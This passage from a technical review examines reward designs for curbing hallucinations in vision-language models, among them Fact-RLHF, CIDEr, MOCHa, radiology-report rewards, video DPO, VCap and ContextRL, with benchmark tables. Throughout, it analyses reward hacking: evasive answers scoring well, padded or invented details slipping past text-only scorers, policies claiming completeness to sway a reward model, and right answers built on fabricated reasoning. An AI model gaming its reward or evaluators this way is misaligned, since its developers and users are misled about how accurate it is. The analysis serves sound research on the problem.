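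Sun and colleagues offer two reasons for the result. Fine-tuning on filtered data never penalises the model for its own mistakes, and the reward model may not have been good enough. A third possible reason is that GPT-4 had captions of the same images when it wrote these dialogues, so the details it invented would mostly have added to the captions rather than contradicted them, and captions are poor at exposing additions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well the reward model handles a policy that contradicts the captions.

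### Human preferences and evasive answers

The paper's most convincing result comes from a blind comparison in which three human evaluators voted on pairs of responses to 96 questions at each model size.

| Preferred response | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 35 | 49 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ | 20 | 11 |
| Tie | 41 | 36 |

The preference at 13B is far too large to be chance, but the preference at 7B is less certain. Sun and colleagues report a p-value of 0.022 at 7B, while a two-sided sign test on the same counts without ties gives about 0.06. They present the study as evidence that LLaVA-RLHF is more helpful, but the votes do not separate helpfulness from accuracy. The study also compares LLaVA-RLHF with the model before reinforcement learning, so it supports the training as a whole but provides little evidence about the effect of the captions, because ordinary RLHF might have won similar votes.

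People's preferences matter here partly because MMHal-Bench rewards caution heavily. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on it, and the 2023 version of their paper recommends using it with LLaVA-Bench. Under the rubric, an uninformative response without hallucination earns 3, while a very informative one with a hallucination earns at most 2. A model that answered every question by saying it could not tell would presumably average 3.0 with no hallucinations, which would beat every model in the paper.

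LLaVA-RLHF did not become evasive in that way, and its answers about the Houston airport photograph show the opposite risk. Before reinforcement learning, the model said the photo was taken at "the Houston airport". Afterwards, it added the unsupported name of a particular airport.

GPT-4 could easily miss this error. The object list it receives for the photograph contains entries such as "Luggage and bags" and "Building", and nothing in the human answer contradicts the airport's name. The prompt also includes a warning that human answers may be incomplete. Like the caption-based reward model, the benchmark can therefore miss plausible but false additions. A policy that learned only to avoid contradicting the captions could look more accurate on the benchmark than it was.

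### Comparisons by other researchers

In RLHF-V, which appeared a few months after LLaVA-RLHF, annotators corrected the wrong parts of a response instead of choosing between two responses. The policy then learned from the original and corrected versions through a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Yu and colleagues used corrections for 1,400 prompts, compared with 10,000 comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF.

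They tested the 13B LLaVA-RLHF alongside the original LLaVA, its successor LLaVA 1.5, and their own model. The first three rows below give the percentage of responses with a hallucination, so lower is better.

| Measure | LLaVA | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA-RLHF | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench (absent COCO objects in descriptions) | 63.0 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 12.2 |
| MHumanEval (all types, labelled by people) | 80.8 | 61.0 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
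| MMHal-Bench (labelled by people) | 70.8 | 52.1 | 65.6 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench, complex questions (higher is better) | 96.3 | 95.2 | 111.4 | 91.6 |

LLaVA-RLHF did better than LLaVA 1.5 on common objects in descriptions, but worse when people counted every kind of hallucination. This would make sense if captions helped the reward model with common objects and little else, but the two models also differ in their earlier training, so the pattern is only suggestive. LLaVA-RLHF was easily the best of the four models on complex questions, for which its reward included a small bonus for length. Yu and colleagues found its answers engaging but often padded with long additions that were less reasonable or relevant.

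The large gap between LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V does not show that captions are a poor source of evidence, because RLHF-V also started from a different model, Muffin, and used higher-resolution images. To compare the feedback more fairly, Yu and colleagues trained their model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons. Training it on just 200 of their own corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. That result favours corrections over choices between whole responses, but the experiment left out Fact-RLHF's reward model and its captions.

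Another experiment tested whether models invent objects because they are typical of a scene, such as a person in a street. For the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of scene, it compared the hallucination rate in that scene with the rate across all images. The rate was 5.2 points higher in the typical scene for LLaVA-RLHF, 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5 and 1.7 for RLHF-V. LLaVA-RLHF therefore relied less on such associations than LLaVA 1.5, though the experiment does not show that LLaVA-RLHF's reward caused the difference.

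Whether LLaVA-RLHF outscores RLHF-V depends on the test. *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (2024) reports MMHal-Bench scores of 2.66 for RLHF-V and 2.53 for the 13B LLaVA-RLHF. On MRHal-Bench, which tests several rounds of dialogue, the 13B LLaVA-RLHF had a cumulative score of 3.26, compared with 2.54 for RLHF-V. The 7B LLaVA-RLHF scored higher than both, at 3.58.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later concluded, in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, that LLaVA-RLHF's reward model had not effectively reduced hallucinations. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, 46.6% of the 7B LLaVA-RLHF's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 34.7% for LLaVA 1.5. At 13B the figures were 38.6% and 31.8%. But on Object HalBench, LLaVA-RLHF did slightly better than LLaVA 1.5 at both sizes. Their table lists LLaVA-RLHF as a version of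 LLaVA 1.5, but LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, so these differences do not measure the effect of Fact-RLHF. Their own method was much more successful and also used privileged context, giving a classifier the correct answer when it decided whether a response contained a hallucination.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The 13B LLaVA-RLHF has a hallucination rate of 38.1% on Object HalBench in the RLHF-V paper and 47.3% in the 2025 comparison. *SHIELD* (2025) notes that OpenAI has deprecated gpt-4-0314, the original MMHal-Bench judge, and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* uses GPT-4.1 mini instead. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) also found that benchmarks of this kind give slightly less repeatable results than others, mainly because the judge's ratings vary. A new model's MMHal-Bench score therefore cannot be compared directly with the 2023 scores of 2.05 and 2.53.

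None of these comparisons involved retraining LLaVA-RLHF with and without captions. Amirloo and colleagues did run PPO on LLaVA 1.6, but with ordinary reward models, so their work is more useful for understanding the problem than for judging whether captions help. One reward model picked the better response in 99% of held-out pairs from its own dataset but in only 34% of pairs from RLHF-V's. When they used it for PPO, the policy's responses collapsed. A reward model trained on a larger and more varied dataset kept training stable, but PPO still did not reliably outperform DPO. Policies with higher rewards did no better on the benchmarks than lower-reward policies that stayed closer to the starting model.

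## Scoring responses against captions and other reference text

In Fact-RLHF, the reward model receives captions together with the image. Many other systems compare the response with reference text alone, without the image. This takes little compute, because a short program or a text-only language model can do the scoring. But the reward can only be as accurate as the reference text, which may be incomplete or wrong.

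### Rewarding similarity to human captions

The earliest rewards of this kind measured how closely a model's caption resembled human captions of the same image. CIDEr, a common choice, splits captions into phrases of up to four words and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. It then uses these weights to calculate the cosine similarity between the model's caption and each human caption, which is high when the two share many rare phrases.

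Developers typically used self-critical training to maximise CIDEr. The model generates one caption by sampling words from its predictions and another by choosing the most probable word each time. Training then makes the sampled caption more likely if it has the higher CIDEr score and less likely otherwise.

In the 2018 experiments by Rohrbach and colleagues, this training often increased hallucinations along with CIDEr. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) found the same pattern in *Let there be a clock on the beach*. One photograph from the 2018 study shows a woman talking on a phone. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores 87, although there is no bench. A caption that mentions only the woman and the phone scores 54. The longer caption probably shares extra phrases with the human captions, such as "sitting on", which outweigh the false word.

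A simplified version of the score shows why guessing can raise a model's score. Suppose a human caption has six important words, all with equal weight, and a model's caption contains three of them and nothing else. The cosine similarity is 3/√(3 × 6), or 0.71. Adding a fourth word raises it to 0.82 if the human caption contains that word and lowers it to 0.61 if not. Guessing therefore raises the average score if the chance of a match is above about 46%.

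This calculation doesn't depend on whether the response is true. If there is a bench in the picture but the person didn't mention it, adding "bench" lowers the score by 0.09, the same as inventing one.

Rohrbach and colleagues also modified a captioner so that it could not name absent objects. For a picture of a bed, the original model described a cat sitting on the bed and scored 69.7. The modified model correctly described a bed with a blanket and a pillow, and scored 52.5. The correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26 across the captions of three models.

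A captioner can score lower on CIDEr, which compares captions with human-written references, and still invent fewer objects. One model learned to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones, instead of maximising CIDEr. It scored 79.3 on CIDEr, compared with 100.4 for the same model with ordinary training, but 8.2% of its captions included an invented object, compared with 10.7%.

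Developers still use similarity rewards, though often alongside a check on facts. For example, *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds two similarity scores, METEOR and BERTScore, to a score for the objects a caption names.

### Checking captions for contradictions

Another approach is to check whether the reference supports the response. Natural language inference (NLI) models label a pair of texts as entailment if the first implies the second, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. "A man is asleep on a sofa" entails "a man is lying down", contradicts "a man is cooking", and is neutral towards "a man is wearing a watch".

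MOCHa, a method from Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, uses an NLI model to penalise contradictions. Its reward is

α(1 − 2p) + (1 − α)B − β log(π/π_init)

Here p is the probability that the model's caption contradicts a human caption, averaged over all the human captions of the image. B is BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context and so gives credit for synonyms. Ben-Kish and colleagues rescale it to range from about −1 to 1. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and α sets the balance between avoiding contradictions and matching the human captions.

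Raising p from 0.05 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.85 points when α is 0.5, the value used in the main experiments. A true detail that the human captions omit is neutral, so it should not lower this part of the reward, which is an advantage over CIDEr.

A model can also exploit the contradiction term by writing very little, since a caption like "A person is in a room" rarely contradicts anything. When Ben-Kish and colleagues used this term alone, the captions lost detail and their general quality fell. When they used BERTScore alone, hallucinations did not decrease. Intermediate values of α reduced hallucinations and improved general quality compared with the starting model.

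They trained two captioning models, BLIP and BLIP-2, with PPO on COCO photographs:

| Measure | BLIP before | BLIP after | BLIP-2 before | BLIP-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of contradiction | 0.244 | 0.206 | 0.207 | 0.199 |
| Captions with an invented COCO object (CHAIR_s) | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Invented objects of any kind (OpenCHAIR) | 19.2% | 18.3% | 17.0% | 16.6% |
| CIDEr | 138.4 | 139.6 | 144.3 | 144.3 |

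The drop in contradictions is weak evidence, since the policy was trained to lower that number. OpenCHAIR is a more independent test, with about 5,000 synthetic images covering about 2,400 types of object, compared with 80 types for CHAIR. A language model decides whether each object in the response fits the caption used to make the image. The improvements on OpenCHAIR are consistent but small. A rival method that targets the 80 COCO objects achieved a lower CHAIR_s than MOCHa on both models but did not change the OpenCHAIR score, which suggests that the contradiction reward has a broader effect.

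Some of the improvement may come from vaguer wording. In one example, BLIP described a person taking "a tray of apples" out of an oven. After training, the phrase became "a pan of food", which is less likely to be wrong partly because it is less specific.

Neutral statements are also a loophole. If the human captions mention only a man on a sofa, a statement about a watch is neutral whether the watch is real or invented. BERTScore may lower the reward for adding the watch, but it does so in both cases.

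### Using radiology reports as references

References tend to be more complete in medicine. Radiologists already write a report for each chest X-ray, so developers can get a professional description without paying for new annotations. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 152,173 such reports and tested two rewards based on them.

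One reward compares the medical terms in the model's report with those in the radiologist's. Precision is the share of the model's terms that also appear in the radiologist's report, and recall is the share of the radiologist's terms that the model includes. The reward is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

Term matching can reward a statement that contradicts the radiologist's report. If the radiologist writes "There is no left pleural effusion" and the model reports that the left-sided pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) has grown, "pleural" and "effusion" both count as matches. The other reward adds an NLI check, which compares the model's sentence with the most similar sentence in the radiologist's report and rejects the matching terms if the two conflict. It can also give credit without an exact match if one sentence entails the other.

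An NLI model trained on other medical text classified only 53.3% of radiology sentence pairs correctly. After Miura and colleagues added 6,000 automatically labelled pairs from X-ray reports to its training data, its accuracy rose to 77.8%.

For evaluation, a separate program extracted five conditions, such as fluid in the lungs, from each report and compared the model's findings with the radiologist's:

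| Reward used with supervised training | CIDEr | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| CIDEr | 67.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| BERTScore | 58.4 | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| BERTScore and term matching | 49.2 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| BERTScore and term matching with NLI | 50.9 | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

Term matching helped the model find more of the conditions the radiologist had reported. Adding NLI made the model's positive findings more reliable, but the model missed more conditions, so the overall F1 stayed the same. Even with NLI, only about half of the conditions the model reported were in the radiologist's report.

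The paper's main claim is a 22.1-point gain in F1 over an earlier system, R2Gen. About 10 points came from a better model before any reinforcement learning, another 10 from BERTScore, and just under 2 from term matching, so most of the gain did not come from the new rewards.

The case against using CIDEr as a reward is stronger on a second collection of X-rays, which the model had not seen in training. There, the CIDEr reward made the reports sound more like a radiologist's, raising the CIDEr score from 64.4 to 97.2, but it also made them less accurate, lowering the clinical F1 from 37.8 to 32.2.

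Two radiologists also compared 100 pairs of reports. They judged the new model's report closer to the reference in 36.5% of cases and R2Gen's in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the rest. However, the new model here used only BERTScore, so the result is only weak evidence about term matching or NLI.

Even a professional reference can contain statements that the policy cannot check. Radiologists often describe changes since an earlier X-ray, but this model received only the current images. In one report, it still wrote that lung volumes were lower than on the prior radiograph. A reward for matching the reference can encourage guesses like this, although the model may have learned to make them during supervised training on the same reports.

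*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) made the term matching more precise by also comparing the relations between terms, using reports in which annotators had marked them. Its method improved measures of factual accuracy and completeness by up to 14.2% and 25.3% on two datasets.

### Scoring answers about videos

Captions are especially attractive for video because a model that scores answers from the video itself must process many frames each time. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) processed each video's frames only once. They had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write 900,000 detailed video captions, each from ten evenly spaced frames. A text-only model, ChatGPT, then used the captions to score answers.

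ChatGPT wrote three question-answer pairs for each of 80,000 captions. Zhang and colleagues used these 240,000 pairs, along with data about still images, for supervised fine-tuning. They then took 20,000 of the questions and sampled six answers to each from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1.0.

ChatGPT received the question, the reference answer, the caption and the policy's answer, then wrote a short explanation and scored the policy's answer from 1 to 5. For each question, Zhang and colleagues randomly picked one answer that scored at least 3 as the preferred response and one that scored below 3 as the rejected response. They dropped questions whose six answers did not include both, which left about 17,000 pairs.

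These pairs trained the final model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, with the DPO loss

−log σ( β log [π(preferred)/π_init(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_init(rejected)] )

Both probabilities depend on the video and the question. The loss has the same form as the pairwise loss for reward models, with each score replaced by β times a log ratio. The caption affects training only by helping to decide which answer counts as preferred, and does not appear in the formula.

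Zhang and colleagues say scoring cost under $20, compared with $3,000 for the 10,000 human comparisons in LLaVA-RLHF. Their figure covers ChatGPT's work but not the GPT-4V captions. It also looks low, because at their price of $1.50 per million tokens, $20 pays for about 111 tokens for each of the 120,000 answers, which leaves little room for a detailed caption. The figure would be more plausible if ChatGPT scored all six answers to a question together.

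To check the scores, they had GPT-4V rate some of the same answers using the video frames. Content filtering left 490 videos with two answers each. The two sets of scores agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.47 and the same answer preferred in over 70% of pairs, excluding ties. The pairs were also fairly easy to judge, since each contained one answer ChatGPT had preferred and one it had not.

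GPT-4V is an imperfect standard here, partly because it also wrote the captions. If it misread the frames in the same way both times, both models' scores would reflect the same error. ChatGPT's average score was 2.9, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4V. ChatGPT may have marked down details that were visible in the video but absent from the caption, or the two models may have different standards.

DPO raised accuracy on three video benchmarks:

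| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| TGIF-QA | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| Mean reported in the paper | 62.65 | 70.75 |

This is a large improvement, but the benchmarks were graded by a slightly later version of ChatGPT than the one that chose the training pairs. Some of the gain could therefore reflect a style of answer that ChatGPT tends to mark as correct. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the reference answers or DPO.

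Zhang and colleagues computed all the preferences before DPO began, so training could not reward the policy for new answers that ChatGPT would overrate, as a live reward might. But if DPO led the policy to make a new kind of mistake, none of the pairs would correct it.

VLM-RLAIF, another video system from 2024, does use a live reward. *Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI judge with extra context about the video chooses between two responses from a fine-tuned model. The judge's choices train a reward model that also draws on written narratives of the videos, and PPO then trains the policy to raise that model's scores.

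The evidence for this reward is mixed. When Shi and colleagues repeated the PPO training with the published reward model and somewhat different settings, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points on three benchmarks. But the original VLM-RLAIF model scored 36.9% on Video-MME, a newer benchmark, slightly below the 37.5% of the model it started from. Its accuracy on questions about time fell from 48.2% to 38.8%. Shi and colleagues suspect reward hacking, perhaps through response length or particular keywords, but they did not test this.

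In an ablation, they kept their own training algorithm and ranked the policy's answers with either GPT-4o, which looked at the video frames, or the VLM-RLAIF reward model. GPT-4o's rankings gave equal or better results on every benchmark. This favours a strong model that can see the video, but GPT-4o differs from the reward model in much more than the evidence it sees. To find out whether the narratives help, researchers would need to train the same reward model with and without them.

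### True details that the caption leaves out

The main objection to all these rewards is that a scorer with no access to the image can mark true details as hallucinations if the caption leaves them out. Rohrbach and colleagues had this problem when they designed CHAIR. The hallucination rate was too high when they counted only the objects in human captions as present, so they also counted those in the object labels.

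Suppose the caption for a street photograph is "A man is selling fruit from a cart." It contains three facts: there is a man, he is selling fruit, and he has a cart. The policy writes three responses:

- **Short:** "A man is selling fruit from a cart."
- **Full and correct:** "A man in a blue cap is selling fruit from a wooden cart, and a bicycle is leaning against the wall behind him."
- **Full with an invention:** The same sentence, but with a dog lying by the wall instead of the bicycle.

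Each longer response contains the three facts from the caption and three others. An ideal scorer that had only the caption would give these results:

| Reward | Short | Full and correct | Full with an invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the response's facts found in the caption | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 for matching facts | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Contradiction term from MOCHa, 1 − 2p | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

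With the F1 reward, GRPO would give the short response an advantage of +1.41 and both longer ones −0.71. The policy would learn to describe less but nothing about the difference between the bicycle and the dog. The contradiction term does not penalize the correct details, but it gives all three responses the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. Better language understanding would not help, because the information that separates the longer responses is only in the image.

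Machine-written captions can also be wrong. If GPT-4V mistakes the bicycle for a motorcycle, a policy that correctly writes "bicycle" loses reward for contradicting the caption, while one that repeats the mistake gains reward. The reference answers in LLaVA-Hound do little to correct such errors, since ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers from the same captions. GPT-4V could also miss anything that happened between its ten frames.

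### VCap: checking the caption against the image

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that tries to keep the benefits of a caption without treating it as complete. It describes the caption as a witness, which reports some of the facts, and the image as an adjudicator, which settles disagreements.

A frozen vision-language model receives the image, the reference caption and the policy's caption. It looks for two kinds of problem:

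- **Omissions:** The reference mentions something that the policy's caption lacks. This counts against the policy only if the image confirms it.
- **Conflicts:** The two captions disagree, for example about the colour of a door. This counts against the policy only if the image shows that the policy is wrong.

The street photograph shows how this differs from a text-only reward. The full, correct response covers everything in the short caption and adds details that don't conflict with it, so it should lose no reward. If the reference had wrongly mentioned a motorcycle, the reward model would score that detail against the image instead.

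#### The hypergeometric formula

Lu and colleagues use a simple probability model to argue that a weak reference can still push the policy in the right direction. Suppose an image contains N facts. The reference mentions m of them, chosen at random. The policy's caption contains c correct facts and e errors. The chance that the policy covers every fact in the reference is

P(complete) = c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

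They also assume that each error replaces one of the N facts at random, such as a blue door described as red, and that the reward model notices the error only if the reference mentions the same fact. The chance that every error escapes notice is

P(no conflict) = (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with e factors in total

These are hypergeometric probabilities, which describe random draws without replacement, like drawing balls from a bag and not putting them back. For an image with 20 facts, they give:

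| Policy's caption | Reference with 1 fact | Reference with 5 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 correct facts: chance of covering the reference | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| 15 correct facts: chance of covering the reference | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 20 correct facts: chance of covering the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 error: chance of no conflict | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 errors: chance of no conflict | 0.85 | 0.40 |

With either reference, the policy does best by including all 20 facts and making no errors. A longer reference only strengthens this incentive. CIDEr, by contrast, is highest when the policy reproduces the reference, including any mistakes in it. The argument for VCap depends on the policy not seeing the reference, because otherwise the policy would only need to repeat the facts in it.

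The model is optimistic in assuming that references mention facts at random. A policy could learn which facts they usually include and ignore the rest. The formula also handles substitutions better than additions. For example, the invented dog in the street photograph would not cause a conflict, because it does not replace any fact in the caption.

In practice, the reward model can catch some errors that the formula would miss, because its instructions ask it to look for any object that is not in the image. The actual reward does not use the formula either. The reward model gives three scores from 0 to 10, which VCap combines as

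0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality

A policy can therefore increase its reward by adding details if completeness rises by two points and correctness falls by only one. The text quality score also penalises statements such as "all elements have been described", which a policy could otherwise add to make the reward model rate its caption as complete.

#### Results with weak references

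Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, with GRPO on about 29,000 images. In the first round, the references were captions that the same model had written before training, so they contained only what it could already write. For the second round, they restarted from the original model and used the first-round model's captions as references.

They evaluated the models on CapMAS and DecapBench, two benchmarks that measure the accuracy and completeness of detailed captions separately. They also repeated the first round with either the reference caption or the image hidden from the reward model:

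| Training | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DecapBench precision | DecapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| VCap, first round | 81.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| VCap, second round | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 |
| First round without the reference | 76.3 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| First round without the image | 81.4 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

The policy clearly improved on its references. When Lu and colleagues instead used the reward to choose the best of eight captions by the original model and fine-tuned it on those, the average score on each benchmark fell slightly. The second round improved most measures further, although precision on DecapBench dropped by 1.4 points.

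The run without the reference gives direct evidence that reference text can help, and LLaVA-RLHF has no comparable experiment. A reward model with only the image did not improve factuality, and it made the captions less complete. Since the references came from the original policy, they probably helped by showing the reward model which details to check. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that models often overlook an error when ranking responses even though they can answer a direct question about it.

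The run without the image is more surprising, because the policy kept most of its gains on CapMAS. Hiding the image should have done a lot of damage if text-only rewards had a severe problem with details that are true but missing from the reference. The loss was clearer on DecapBench, where recall rose by less than one point instead of three. One would expect this if the reward model had mistaken some correct details for errors, but CapMAS coverage did not show the same loss. The references were also detailed captions by a modern model, so the result may not apply to a single short sentence like the one about the fruit seller.

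The results for video are less favourable. On VCapsBench, the first round raised accuracy from 63.3% to 71.3%, but it also raised the rate of inconsistencies from 11.8% to 14.0%. Lu and colleagues point out that a more detailed caption contains more claims that could be wrong.

Length also complicates the human evaluation. Annotators confirmed omissions and errors in five models' captions of 500 images. VCap had the best average rank, but its captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 497 for the next longest, by Seed 2.0 Pro. VCap's captions had only 4% fewer confirmed omissions than Seed's (4,137 against 4,289) despite being three times as long, and 12% more confirmed errors (494 against 442). A model proposed the possible errors by comparing the captions with one another, so it may have missed invented details that only VCap mentioned.

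The VCap reward agreed with the human rankings on 61.1% of caption pairs. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random choice, but they counted ties as agreement, which would also raise the random figure.

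## Checking responses against dataset answers and worked solutions

The answer to a narrow question can be complete, unlike a caption, which covers only part of a picture. If the question is how many horses are in a photograph and the dataset answer is 4, a short program can check the policy's final answer without the image or a language model. Rewards of this kind have become standard for training vision-language models to reason. Their weakness is that the program checks only the final answer and not the several sentences about the picture that usually come before it.

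### How a known answer becomes a reward

The policy writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place, such as a box. A program extracts that answer and compares it with the one in the dataset. *HopChain* (2026) gives the usual formula:

R = 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the dataset answer, and 0 otherwise

Fact-RLHF's correctness reward worked in much the same way, but it was one of several terms in the total reward. In many newer systems, the reward depends only on whether the response matches the dataset answer, apart from some points for following the required format.

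Exact matching suits numbers, multiple-choice letters and "yes" or "no". If the answer has several possible wordings, such as "lorry" and "truck", a judge model can compare meanings instead. A judge can also assess more than the answer. In *RuCL* (2026), the judge receives the image, the question, the dataset answer, the response and a list of criteria, and scores the response 0 or 1 on each criterion.

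Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to the horse question and five end in the correct answer, 4. With exact matching, each of those five gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training makes all the text in the five correct responses more likely, including any false descriptions. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

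### Right answers with invented evidence

In their work on ContextRL, Lu and colleagues show a response to the horse question that describes a black horse with white markings on the far left, another black horse beside it, a pink horse near the fence, and a second pink horse in the lower right corner, partly hidden by the fence. It answers four, which is correct, so exact matching would give it full marks. But there is no second pink horse. The response missed a pale pony on the far left and invented a horse, so the total was still right.

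Wang and colleagues describe a general weakness of rewards that check only the outcome, which is that a valid derivation and a fabricated one score the same if they reach the same answer.

A response whose reasoning contradicts its own answer is the easiest version of the problem to measure. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which is correct. When Jia, Zhang and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an answer-only reward, its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, while the share of responses that were right but contradicted themselves grew from about 2% to 6%. When those responses are not counted as correct, accuracy barely changed (47.3% before training, 47.4% after).

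The horse response would pass that test, because its reasoning leads to four. Finding errors like the invented horse requires comparing the reasoning with the image. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted a model's failures on WeMath, a set of visual maths problems, into misreadings of the image and mistakes in logic or calculation. Training with an answer-only reward greatly reduced the mistakes in logic but hardly changed the number of misreadings.

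### Earning the reward without looking

The policy may not need the training images to improve. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model on geometry questions with every image replaced by a plain grey canvas. Its accuracy when tested with real images rose by 12.5 points, compared with 23.8 points for a model trained on real images. A 7B model trained on grey canvases gained 78% as much as it did when trained on real images. Better formatting doesn't seem to explain this, since the 3B result was about the same on questions for which the starting model already gave a readable answer.

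Training on real images did not always improve the model's perception, either. In two longer runs at 3B, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%. Ye and colleagues also gave the model pairs of plots in which one point had moved, and asked for that point's coordinate in each. But the share of pairs for which it answered correctly on both plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

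They suggest changing the questions so that only a model that uses the image can earn the reward. One of their plots contains eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The answer is −1 in one version and 6 in another, where the lowest point has moved sideways. The question is worded identically for both versions, so a policy that ignores the plot cannot get both right.

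Training on 2,880 prompts of this kind, with an ordinary answer-and-format reward, raised a 7B model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any in its training data. A model trained on grey canvases gained almost nothing. This is strong evidence that rewarding correct answers can be enough to teach a visual skill, given the right questions. But the plots are synthetic, and a program generated both the questions and their exact answers. For ordinary photographs, it would be much harder to write questions whose answers no model could guess.

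Ye and colleagues also tried adding to the policy's own prompt a caption that answered the training question. The images and the reward stayed the same, but the gain shrank by nearly two thirds. This supports giving such evidence only to the scorer.

### Checking the steps without the image

Another option is to keep the questions and check more of each response. The cheapest methods do this with text alone.

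AutoRubric, from Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, makes its own references. A model attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the dataset answer, a text-only language model lists the steps that recur among them, on the theory that steps shared by many successful solutions are probably necessary. This gave an average of 3.5 checkpoints for each of 26,144 problems, about two thirds of the training set. The reward is

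λ · (1 if the answer is right) + (1 − λ) · (share of checkpoints the response meets)

Here λ sets the weight of the answer. The table shows average results on five benchmarks. "Consistent accuracy" counts only right answers that agree with the response's own reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Answer and a judge with general criteria | 53.1% | 49.4% |
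| Answer and a judge with checkpoints | 55.3% | 53.2% |

The checkpoints clearly made the reasoning more consistent, but each training step took about 40% longer. They probably do less to prevent invented objects. The judge that compares a response with the checkpoints is also a text-only model, so if a checkpoint requires the response to identify four horses, an invented horse counts toward the four. If most of the successful attempts misread the image in the same way, that misreading can also become a checkpoint.

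*Prioritizing the Best* uses a text-only judge to rank the responses that reach the right answer to a question. If four responses are right and the judge ranks one first, two tied in the middle and one last, their total rewards are 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, while wrong responses stay at 0. This raised consistent accuracy from 47.4% with the answer-only reward to 54.7%. But the judge cannot check responses against the image. Jia and colleagues also tested a judge that scores responses one at a time and was instructed not to treat a detail as an error in itself if it could plausibly have come from the image. That judge could therefore accept an invented detail, such as a horse partly hidden by a fence.

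*StructReward* (2026) compares only the intermediate results, such as numbers and expressions, with the correct steps of a reference solution. A program can do this reliably without a judge model, but the method doesn't score the explanation around those results. *Genesis* (2026) scores the reasoning for logic, completeness and consistency, but gives the final answer top priority.

### ContextRL: a scorer with a worked solution

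ContextRL, which Lu and colleagues published in February 2026, gives its scorer both the image and a full worked solution. The policy is Qwen3-VL-8B and the scorer is Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family.

Lu and colleagues began with about 250,000 questions that had dataset answers but no solutions. They had the policy try each question four times and dropped the ones it always got right. The 32B model then solved the remaining questions, and where it produced right answers, it picked the best solution as the reference. After balancing for difficulty, about 29,000 questions remained, a little over half of them general questions about images and the rest mathematics.

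During training, the scorer first checks whether a response's reasoning agrees with its own final answer. If it does, the scorer then checks that the response contains no hallucinations, that its logic holds and that its answer matches the reference. A response earns the reward only if it passes every check. The scorer is instructed to treat the image as the truth and the worked solution as an aid, so a good response doesn't have to follow the solution's steps.

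This standard is strict. In another of the paper's examples, a question asks which of two pairs of magnets has the stronger force between them. The response picks the right pair but says the magnets in one pair attract when the image shows them repelling. The mistake does not affect the choice, but the scorer still gives the response 0, the same score as a wrong answer.

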